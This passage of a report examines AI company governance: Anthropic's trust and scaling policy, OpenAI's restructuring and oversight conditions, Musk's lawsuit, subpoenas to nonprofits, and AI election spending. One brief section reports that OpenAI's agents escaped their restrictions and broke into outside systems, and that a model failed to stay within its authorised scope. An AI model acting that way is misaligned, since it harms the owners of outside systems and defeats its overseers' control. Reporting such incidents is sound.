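Outside investors therefore can't abolish the trust if even one founder objects, which answers much of the original criticism. But the trust is supposed to check the founders themselves. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their powers. One dissenting founder could prevent this, but trustees who know it could happen still have a reason to avoid the dispute.

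### Pressure from partners, suppliers and staff

In November 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the company could have a crisis like OpenAI's. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. His answer reassured people who feared a chief executive's sudden dismissal, but it would worry anyone who wants a board that can remove one for good cause.

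TIME was more concerned about Amazon and Google, which had supplied most of the $7 billion that Anthropic raised in the year before May 2024. Their Class N shares now carry almost no votes, and Amazon has accepted a 12% cap on its stake. But Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Anthropic could therefore lose money from Google if a delay reduced its sales enough, even if Google made no demands.

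Anthropic's suppliers may limit it more than its investors do. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and it raised $107 billion in November. Together these would cover about 30% of its commitments to buy computing power, which thezvi puts at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic must pay for much of that capacity whether or not it uses it. It could easily afford a short pause in training, and it could keep selling its existing models during a pause. But a long pause might leave it unable to pay its bills if customers moved to competitors' newer models.

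Employees also have a great deal to lose. Anthropic's 5,300 staff hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though the shares are surely distributed very unevenly. A safety decision that cut the share price by 10% would cost employees an average of $4.4 million each on paper. OpenAI's staff had far less at stake when nearly all of them threatened to leave in 2023. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic allots the employees' special Class E votes almost entirely according to how many shares they have pledged to charity. This gives more weight to people who have already given up some of the gains.

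The founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Each had a stake worth more than $20 billion after the listing, and would still have over $4 billion after donating 80% of it. Amodei has responded to concerns about money by saying that the listing made the company financially stronger and therefore better able to do the right thing. Anthropic also warned investors that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its mission.

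### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a frontier developer, in September 2023. It took the idea from laboratories that handle dangerous germs, where deadlier germs need stricter containment. Anthropic assigned its models to AI Safety Levels and placed the Claude of that time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to act autonomously. Level 3 required much stronger protection against theft and misuse, and Anthropic promised to test its models regularly as they grew.

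Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if a model reached a level before the safeguards for that level were ready. This promise was more specific than OpenAI's conditions for changing course, because Anthropic named a kind of test result and what it would do in response.

The promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, from October 2024, went further by saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the American government to act.

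Anthropic first used level 3 in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model needed it. Days earlier, it had narrowed the level's security standard to exclude theft by the most sophisticated members of its own staff. The change may have been sensible, since few companies could stop such theft. But relaxing a standard just before having to meet it gives outsiders a reason to doubt the company's other standards.

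Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic committed instead to publishing roadmaps of its planned safety work and reports on the risks of its models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

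Chris Painter of the model-testing organisation METR responded that the change showed how far methods for assessing and reducing risk had fallen behind the models. He also feared that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm.

Kaplan's argument has some merit, since a company that stops alone may not make anyone safer. But if every developer adopted the same rule, only one with a clear lead would ever pause. No developer would pause in a close race, when the temptation to neglect safety is strongest. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. The old promise, moreover, gave rivals and governments a commitment they could copy.

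Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos fits the new rule. In April 2026 the company restricted access to the model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and in June it released a related model with extra safeguards. Stavros Gadinis, who teaches law at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders helped delay Mythos, but that they felt they were "leading the pack" at the time.

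On the day of the listing, Amodei made a promise that sounded closer to the old one. He said Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He made no exception for competitors but named no test that would trigger a delay. thezvi had concluded from the company's filing a few weeks earlier that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

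### What the trust's silence means

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trustees therefore had no veto over version 3.0. The directors they had elected became a majority of the board only when Narasimhan joined two months later.

The trustees did not publicly object when Anthropic withdrew the promise, and they are not known to have publicly opposed management on anything. They may have agreed with the change, or won concessions in private that a public argument would have put at risk. Good boards settle most disagreements privately. But trustees who lacked information, expertise or the will to confront the founders would also have stayed silent.

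Anthropic (2026) ended its annual *Public Benefit Report* with a commentary from the trust. The trustees could use this commentary to state how often they had advised against a decision and how often management had gone ahead anyway. This could tell outsiders more without revealing any secrets about the models.

### Reporting a breach

A safety policy also depends on employees who notice when the company breaks it. Staff could already report breaches anonymously by 2024, and version 2.0 set out what should happen next:

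1. The report goes to the responsible scaling officer, or to at least one director if it concerns the officer's own conduct.
2. Anthropic investigates and protects the person who reported it from retaliation.
3. If the report proves correct, the company takes corrective action in proportion to the breach and records it.
4. The officer regularly tells the board about serious cases and overall trends.

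Version 2.0 also stopped Anthropic from using non-disparagement agreements to keep people quiet about safety.

Anthropic disclosed a few breaches when it published that version. For instance, it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests might have underestimated what the models could do. It judged that none of this had made the models significantly less safe. Anthropic found these lapses in its own review of its first year under the policy and didn't attribute any of them to an anonymous report. No such report is publicly known to have delayed a model or changed a decision about one.

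Complaints under the procedure go to the responsible scaling officer, who has power but isn't independent. Kaplan took over the role from Sam McCandlish in October 2024. Both are founders with stakes now worth more than $20 billion, and both help to decide how the founders use their majority of the votes. An employee who reports that a launch breaks the policy is therefore asking the officer to delay something he stands to gain from. An officer in that position may still handle complaints honestly, and his seniority makes it easier for him to stop a release.

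The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board is now a better candidate to receive such reports. In October 2026 its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the trust had elected. Later that autumn the company also agreed to let METR examine its work from the inside. If staff could report directly to the committee, the founders would no longer be the first to judge complaints about their own decisions.

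## 2024 to 2026: OpenAI's restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

While Anthropic's trust was gaining directors, OpenAI tried to free its business from the charity that controlled it. The charity's board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned. In December 2024 the company proposed ending the charity's control, but two state attorneys general prevented this. Elon Musk also sued to reverse OpenAI's turn towards profit. He lost in May 2026, but no court decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose.

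### The plan and its opponents

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that its board was considering turning the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, which would run all of OpenAI's operations. The charity would give up control in return for some of those shares, and would spend its money on causes such as health care and education.

OpenAI justified the plan by its need for capital. It argued that its board could not directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission, and that it had to "raise the necessary capital with conventional terms" (quoted in All Things How). Investors' terms were unusual because OpenAI capped their returns and, as Fortune (2024) noted, they would get no financial benefit from AGI itself. The Japanese investor SoftBank, which led a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, could cut the round to $20 billion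 if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He asked who would hold the voting rights, and worried that a well-funded charity alongside the business would leave the business free to become a "normal company".

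In April 2025, twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo and Hilton, asked the judge in Musk's case to consider their view that the charity's control was essential to the mission. The same month, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. A coalition called Not For Private Gain argued that control over the development of AGI was so central to the mission that giving it up would breach the charity's duty to the public.

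OpenAI complained of "serious misconceptions" about its plans in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 15 May. It had already changed those plans, announcing on 5 May that the charity would keep control of the new corporation. It still wanted ordinary shares for investors because it needed money for computing power. OpenAI said it could supply far less AI than people wanted and had to limit how much they used.

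Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had been reviewing the restructuring since October 2024. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI's chairman, Taylor, largely agreed, writing in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company had made several changes after such discussions and was better for them. SoftBank's deadline probably strengthened the officials' position, since a long court fight with either state could have made OpenAI miss it. Only the attorneys general could make OpenAI act on the arguments that the former employees and charities had made in public.

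The outcome also casts doubt on OpenAI's claim about capital. OpenAI kept the charity in control, and within a year investors had given it three times as much in one round as SoftBank's group had promised. Investors apparently cared more about removing the cap on returns than about ending the charity's control. They also may not have expected the charity to use that control.

### What the Foundation owns

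OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Investors then valued OpenAI at about $500 billion, so the Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant for more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

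New investment has since diluted the stake. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a round that closed in March 2026 and valued it at $852 billion, including the new money. The older shares therefore made up $730 billion of that value, and 26% of them would be worth about $190 billion, or 22% of the company. This is an estimate, because OpenAI may have issued other shares. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in September 2026, according to Reuters, the same stake would be worth roughly $300 billion.

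Whether the charity got a good deal depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Under the old structure, it would have received everything above the investors' caps. Suppose, for illustration, that those caps totaled $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually returned $500 billion, the charity would have received nothing under the old structure, whereas its 26% stake would pay $130 billion. If OpenAI returned $5 trillion, the charity would have received $4 trillion under the old structure but would get $1.3 trillion under the new one. The two structures pay the same at about $1.35 trillion. The charity therefore does better under the new structure if OpenAI's success is ordinary and worse if it is extreme, which is the case the caps were designed for. The warrant makes up for some of that loss.

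The charity's board also gave up some of its power to decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, a decision that would have ended Microsoft's access to new technology. Under the October 2025 deal, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim that OpenAI had done so. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or 2030, whichever came first.

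### What the attorneys general required

Neither state approved the restructuring outright. Each attorney general agreed not to object to it, on conditions. Jennings published hers in a statement, and Bonta's are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. These are the most important:

- The Foundation alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and it can remove them.
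- OpenAI Group has the same mission as the Foundation. It needs the Foundation's written consent to change that mission, to sell the company or, with narrow exceptions, to create other shares that elect directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' returns.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can demand safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
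- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but may observe all its meetings and receives the same regular information as its directors, along with anything extra they receive about safety.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a weakening of its right to appoint directors.

The rule about safety decisions is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, because OpenAI Group's directors may not consider profit when they decide on safety. Which decisions count as safety decisions is less clear. A launch date affects both safety and revenue, and directors who call it a commercial matter can take revenue into account.

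The wording leaves other gaps. The Foundation has the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them, so the company's charter could let shareholders remove them too, though the Foundation would still choose the replacements. The Foundation may also give up its special shares, and therefore its control, if its own board decides to. California could respond to the notice by going to court, but it has no veto.

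Delaware also required OpenAI Group to follow the principles in the 2018 Charter. OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 omit the Charter's promise to assist a careful rival, but the company kept the Charter on its website and may argue that both documents apply. The attorneys general are in the best position to ask which document governs if such a rival appears.

In its *November update*, Not For Private Gain compared the result with the original plan, which would have produced a typical public benefit corporation and a separate charity with no explicit role in AI safety. By this measure the opponents won a great deal. But Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the charity had ever imposed its values on the business.

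### Whether the Foundation is independent

Weissman's objection is hard to dismiss because the two boards have mostly the same members. When the restructuring closed, eight of the Foundation's nine directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee.

Formally, the Foundation controls the company. Its directors still elect their own successors and choose the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. But the two boards have mostly the same members, so if the Foundation's directors wanted to remove the company's board for neglecting safety, they would mostly be removing themselves. They would first have to conclude that they had made a serious mistake as company directors.

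One advantage of the overlap is that people who sit on both boards routinely see the business's plans and accounts. The directors of 2023 knew too little about the business and had to rely on Altman. Two wholly separate boards might be more independent, but they might also be easier to mislead. California's memorandum also requires members of both boards to take yearly training on their duties to each.

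Both states asked for slightly more separation between the Foundation's board and the company's within a year. Delaware asked that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, have no seat on the company's board. Paul Christiano became the second on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, when he joined the Foundation's board and the safety committee. He attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). California's version of the condition refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already serving in October 2025. If so, Christiano's appointment wouldn't satisfy it.

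Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee who had worked at OpenAI until 2021, brought technical expertise to the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, figures he called subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

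The Foundation also has a financial incentive to avoid delays, because it owns more than a fifth of the company it supervises. A delay that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would cost the Foundation about $19 billion at the March 2026 price, leaving it less to spend on medical research or anything else. The conditions forbid the company's directors and the members of the safety committee to consider such losses when they make safety decisions, but a sincere director may still find the losses hard to disregard.

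### The power to halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee has more formal power than any comparable body at the other four companies. OpenAI's business must give it a contractual "effective approval right" over actions that concern safety, and California receives a copy of the contract. The committee had four members when the restructuring closed, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

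The committee relies on the company's managers for information. Kolter is entitled to whatever the company's directors receive, so managers can't tell the board more than they tell him. But they could still withhold information from both, or mislead the board, as Altman reportedly did over the GPT-4 approvals. Neither state's conditions give the committee its own staff to test models or let employees report to it directly.

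The committee has never publicly stopped a release. In 2025, Kolter declined to say whether it had done so privately, citing confidentiality. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, relayed a TechCrunch report that the committee has the final say on whether models such as GPT-6 Astra are released, so it presumably allowed that release in September 2026. Kolter had made no public comment on the incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions and broke into outside computer systems, and OpenAI didn't answer when TechCrunch asked what he thought of them.

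After those incidents, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August, and in September it paused more work on its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. It isn't publicly known whether the committee insisted on these decisions, approved them or only heard about them afterwards.

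The three possibilities imply very different things about the committee. If it forced a delay that Altman opposed, OpenAI's charity has real control. If managers chose the delays themselves, they showed good judgment that summer, but the delays don't show what the committee would do when managers want to go ahead. Christiano wrote that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee could meet that standard by publishing how often it has required changes or delays, which would reveal nothing about the models.

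### Musk's case against OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He left its board in 2018 and sued in federal court in August 2024. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had raised money by promising a charity that would develop AI safely and share its research, then turned it into a source of wealth for themselves and Microsoft.

Musk began with 26 claims, and four remained against OpenAI when the case went to trial in April 2026, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). Two alleged forms of fraud, and the jury never ruled on them. The other two were breach of charitable trust, which means using a gift for something other than its intended purpose, and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a gain that in fairness belongs to somebody else. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI breach the trust.

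The first of these depends on whether a trust existed. A donor can create one by giving money on binding terms, but usually not just by giving to a charity whose plans they like. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the question a "toss-up" in March 2025, when she refused to block the restructuring before trial. She also pointed to evidence that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

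That evidence was central to OpenAI's defence. OpenAI portrayed Musk as a competitor who wanted to damage it after failing to control it. He already ran xAI when he bid for OpenAI's assets in February 2025. Three weeks before the trial, Jason Kwon asked both attorneys general to investigate him for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). OpenAI also used the case to subpoena nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring. Musk's motives gave the jury a reason to doubt his version of what the founders had agreed, though they don't show whether OpenAI broke a promise.

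In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers kept the attorneys general's decisions from the jury because nobody from either office would be there for Musk's lawyers to question. She also excluded WilmerHale's findings on Altman's dismissal. She let Stuart Russell testify for Musk that AI companies have strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks, but not that the risks could become catastrophic.

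### How much he asked for

Press reports of Musk's demand ranged from $100 billion to $150 billion. In January 2026 he told the court he wanted $65.50 to $109.43 billion from OpenAI and $13.30 to $25.06 billion from Microsoft, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026). The total, $78.8 to $134.5 billion, would have gone to Musk himself. His expert started from the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake and attributed 50% to 75% of it to Musk's contributions. Half of the Foundation's $130 billion stake is $65 billion, close to the low end of the range he sought from OpenAI.

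Three weeks before the trial, Musk (2026) changed his demands in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, naming no sum and asking for nothing for himself. He asked the court to return all improper gains to OpenAI's charity, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, hold OpenAI permanently to its founding promises and undo the 2025 restructuring. Newspapers kept reporting the January total of $134 billion, which has a basis in the court record but was no longer his formal demand when the trial began. The record contains no claim for $150 billion.

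The change made Musk look less greedy but weakened his legal position. In May 2025 the judge had dismissed the claims he brought on the charity's behalf, because he had no legal right to bring them. He could continue only as a donor who had himself been wronged. OpenAI objected that demanding money for the charity revived one of the dismissed claims. It also quoted Musk's expert on charities, David Schizer, who had testified that his concern was with OpenAI's earlier restructurings and not the one in 2025.

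### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury found, after deliberating for less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, who accepted the verdict the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

Time limits on lawsuits usually run from when the claimant knew, or should have known, of the wrong. The cut-off dates for the three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to devtake. If Musk could have discovered the alleged breaches before those dates, he had sued too late. The capped-profit company and Microsoft's first investment had been public since 2019. Musk argued that he only concluded in 2023 that OpenAI was becoming a for-profit venture.

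Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that the jurors were told to stop if they found that Musk had filed his claims too late. They did find this, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises, whether anyone had profited unfairly or whether Microsoft had helped. OpenAI won the case without a ruling on whether its conduct had been lawful.

Musk said he would appeal, but a party can normally appeal only when a whole case has ended, and the judge had left his competition claims for a second phase. On 19 May he asked her to make the first phase final so that he could appeal at once. By August 2026 she had not done so, and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq. In July she had sent the whole dispute to a mediator, so a settlement could end it before a higher court hears it.

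On appeal, Musk would probably have to show that Gonzalez Rogers herself was wrong about the dates. The law professor Shari Diamond said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that advisory verdicts have "no standing" with a higher court, though a jury's agreement makes the result look more legitimate. Even if Musk won the appeal, the higher court would most likely send the case back for a trial on the questions the jurors skipped.

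### Who else can enforce a charity's purpose

A charity's beneficiaries usually cannot sue it. OpenAI's beneficiaries are, in Delaware's words, "all of humanity", and courts could not cope if each of them had the right to sue. The law therefore leaves enforcement mainly to the attorney general. In California, a charity's directors and officers can also sue over a breach of its purpose, and the attorney general may authorise a private person to do so. Only another director, the attorney general or a large enough group of the charity's voting members can ask a court to remove a director, and OpenAI's charity has no voting members. Musk left the board in 2018, so he no longer had the right to ask a court to remove Altman.

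The attorneys general kept their right to act against OpenAI. California's promise not to object depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told it, and the memorandum states that it decides nothing about other litigation. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute over the memorandum's terms. Not For Private Gain quoted Jennings reminding the public that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". In principle, either attorney general could still ask a court to decide the question that Musk's jury never reached.

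Elected officials also care about jobs and tax revenue. Bonta's memorandum opens with OpenAI's contributions to both in California, and its first term commits the company to keeping its headquarters there. An attorney general who threatened to break up OpenAI's structure would also be threatening a large employer. That didn't stop Bonta from negotiating the safety terms, but it may make any successor slower to enforce them.

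He also has limited means of finding out about a breach. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board twice a year. He may hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review transactions that require advance notice, such as a change of control. The release of a dangerous model is not one of them. His office would have to find and pay its own experts to judge whether the safety committee had been right to allow such a release, and someone inside OpenAI would probably first have to tell it that something was wrong.

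## 2025 to 2026: How companies answered outside critics

Nonprofits had helped persuade two attorneys general to keep OpenAI's charity in control of its business. In the summer of 2025, while the two were still reviewing the restructuring, OpenAI's lawyers began demanding documents from several of those nonprofits. AI companies and their investors also started spending heavily on elections, in which Anthropic and OpenAI's president backed opposite sides.

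### What a subpoena costs an outsider

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence. In an American federal lawsuit, each side's lawyers can send one to people outside the case without a judge's approval. The demand must be relevant to the dispute, and the lawyers must take reasonable steps to avoid burdening the recipient unduly. A recipient who thinks the demand is excessive can object in writing. The lawyers must then drop the demand, narrow it or ask a judge to enforce it.

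A small organisation still has to find a lawyer, preserve its messages and work out which ones the subpoena covers. If a lawyer charges $400 an hour and needs 40 hours to read a nonprofit's emails and negotiate over them, the bill is $16,000. The Midas Project, one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed, took in less than $75,000 the year before, so that bill would have used up more than a fifth of its income. A written objection costs much less, but only a recipient who gets legal advice is likely to know that.

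### What OpenAI demanded

Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time staff, worked on SB 53, California's law on AI transparency and whistleblowers. It also filed an amicus brief, which gives a court an outsider's views, supporting some of Musk's arguments against OpenAI's restructuring. Krietzberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* that OpenAI served separate subpoenas on Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in early August 2025. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

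On 19 August a process server knocked at Tyler Johnston's door in Oklahoma. Johnston is the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project had published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on OpenAI's change from a small nonprofit into a large business. The Midas Project had also organised an open letter, with more than 10,000 signatures, asking OpenAI to be more transparent about its restructuring.

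OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). They included the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). OpenAI subpoenaed Max Tegmark in August and his Future of Life Institute on 2 October.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the nine requests in the Encode subpoena, which thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduced. Six of them concerned Musk, Meta or attempts to buy OpenAI. The other three had no such limit:

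- the name of everyone who had ever funded Encode, with dates and amounts
- all documents about OpenAI's governance and any possible change to it
- all documents about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI

The subpoena to The Midas Project also requested information on all its funders and everything it had on OpenAI's governance, but did not mention SB 53. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly had to look for documents on two other California bills. One was SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the other might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring.

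These requests threatened other people's privacy as well as the nonprofits' budgets. Johnston had drawn on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees for *The OpenAI Files*. He said OpenAI was in effect asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. Former employees who expect OpenAI to learn their names have reason not to talk to its critics, even though the company no longer forbids them to criticise it.

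Johnston's lawyer told him he didn't have to produce everything, but the subpoena still harmed him. When he tried to buy insurance against legal costs, every insurer turned him down, and at least one said it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. Without insurance, a single lawsuit could close an organisation of that size, even if the claim had no merit.

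### OpenAI's defence and a doubt from inside

OpenAI had a legal basis for asking about Musk and looking for evidence that he was working through other people. It had filed counterclaims accusing him of harassing the company, partly through a sham $97.4 billion offer for its assets, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers let those claims proceed in August 2025, according to The Star's *Musk's lawyers try to stop OpenAI obtaining bid documents from Meta* (2025).

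Kwon defended the subpoenas on X in October, after Calvin described his experience there. He said that Encode had chosen to enter the case on Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, and that a subpoena was a routine way to find out who was behind it. He added that some of the other groups were newly formed and had campaigned for the outcome Musk wanted. He said that requests for "all" documents are standard, and that lawyers on both sides then negotiate to narrow them. He also said that deputies often serve legal papers as a part-time job, and that the deputy who served Calvin had phoned him beforehand.

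Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, argued that the public should know whether the advocacy groups' backers held stakes in competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. The concern is reasonable because a rival could secretly pay for a campaign and pass off its commercial interest as public opinion.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, was not convinced. He did not always side with the company's critics, and had criticised part of the Right to Warn letter the year before. He wrote on X, in a personal capacity, that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He thought Musk was certainly out to get OpenAI, but that the company could fight him with information that was already public. He warned it against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", and said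 that power goes wrong through many small, borderline choices that nobody challenges.

### What the courts decided

The court grew sceptical of OpenAI's requests within weeks. A judge who had allowed the company to look into Musk's bid said in August that she was reconsidering because of how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". At the end of that month a magistrate judge, who handles such disputes before trial, blocked further demands about the bid and any part Meta played in it until a later phase of the case (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

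That ruling concerned the bid. No published ruling deals with the subpoenas to the nonprofits, because the dispute over them apparently never reached a judge. Encode objected and handed over nothing, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Kwon said Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the documents and refused to respond to other requests, and that the period for gathering evidence had closed.

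### A search for Musk's money or intimidation

OpenAI had some reason to suspect that Musk was working with others. Fortune (2025) reported from court filings that he had approached Zuckerberg about financing the bid, although neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed up to it. Musk also gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, so it was not far-fetched to ask the institute about him.

But OpenAI has published nothing that connects Encode, The Midas Project or the San Francisco Foundation to either man. The foundation's Judith Bell says the foundation had told OpenAI at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. OpenAI suspected CANI partly because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple who owned the house had named the company after the street's former name.

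Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, disputed Kwon's account in detail. Page had worked with several of the groups on the Not For Private Gain letter, so he was not neutral, but people can check most of his points. Encode's brief already included information about its funding. Three of the other groups had never filed a brief in Musk's case. All of them had publicly criticised Musk and campaigned against the restructuring.

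The scope of the requests is better evidence of OpenAI's motive than the choice of targets, since someone looking for Musk's hidden allies would also start with people who were campaigning for what he wanted. A full list of funders could have exposed money that Musk had passed through an intermediary. But OpenAI could have learned about Musk from Encode's messages to legislators about SB 53 only if he was involved, and a separate part of the same request already covered that possibility.

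The journalist Timothy Lee suggested a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI hired aggressive lawyers and didn't supervise them closely. Kwon's remark about standard language fits this explanation. But after reading the requests, Kwon defended them instead of withdrawing those unrelated to Musk.

The evidence best supports the view that OpenAI's suspicion was genuine but its demands were far broader than it could justify. Nobody has produced a message showing that its managers meant to frighten critics. But Johnston lost access to insurance regardless of their intent, and OpenAI could have avoided much of the harm by asking each group only about Musk and his associates. It could also have offered to pay the groups' legal fees, as the Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann suggested to Field.

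### The lobbying over SB 53

Kwon also insisted that OpenAI "did not oppose" SB 53 and had only offered comments on how to harmonise it with other standards. While legislators were still negotiating the bill, the company had written to Newsom's office to propose that California treat a developer as complying with the state's rules if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the European Union's code of practice for AI (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*).

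OpenAI had already done both, so it would have met much of the law's requirements as soon as the law took effect. The company had a fair argument that overlapping rules create paperwork without making anyone safer. But a developer can withdraw from a voluntary federal agreement, and if OpenAI had done so, California would have had little left to enforce. Asking for an exemption this wide is close to opposing the law, even if the company never asked Newsom to veto it.

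Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, then wrote that the company had "worked to improve" the bill and that the final version offered a clearer path to a single federal standard. Calvin said this claim was one reason he spoke publicly about the subpoena.

Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. Developers had also disagreed over SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed that bill, Musk supported it, and Anthropic said after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI's leaders told staff they were free to support the bill publicly.

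### Money for the 2026 elections

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025. It copied a method from the cryptocurrency industry, which had built a large fund to reward friendly candidates in both parties and punish unfriendly ones.

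The network raised $125 million in its first few months, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. The network has one committee for Democrats, one for Republicans and a nonprofit arm that can run advertisements without naming its donors. O'Leary's argument about hidden funding applies to that arm as much as to OpenAI's critics.

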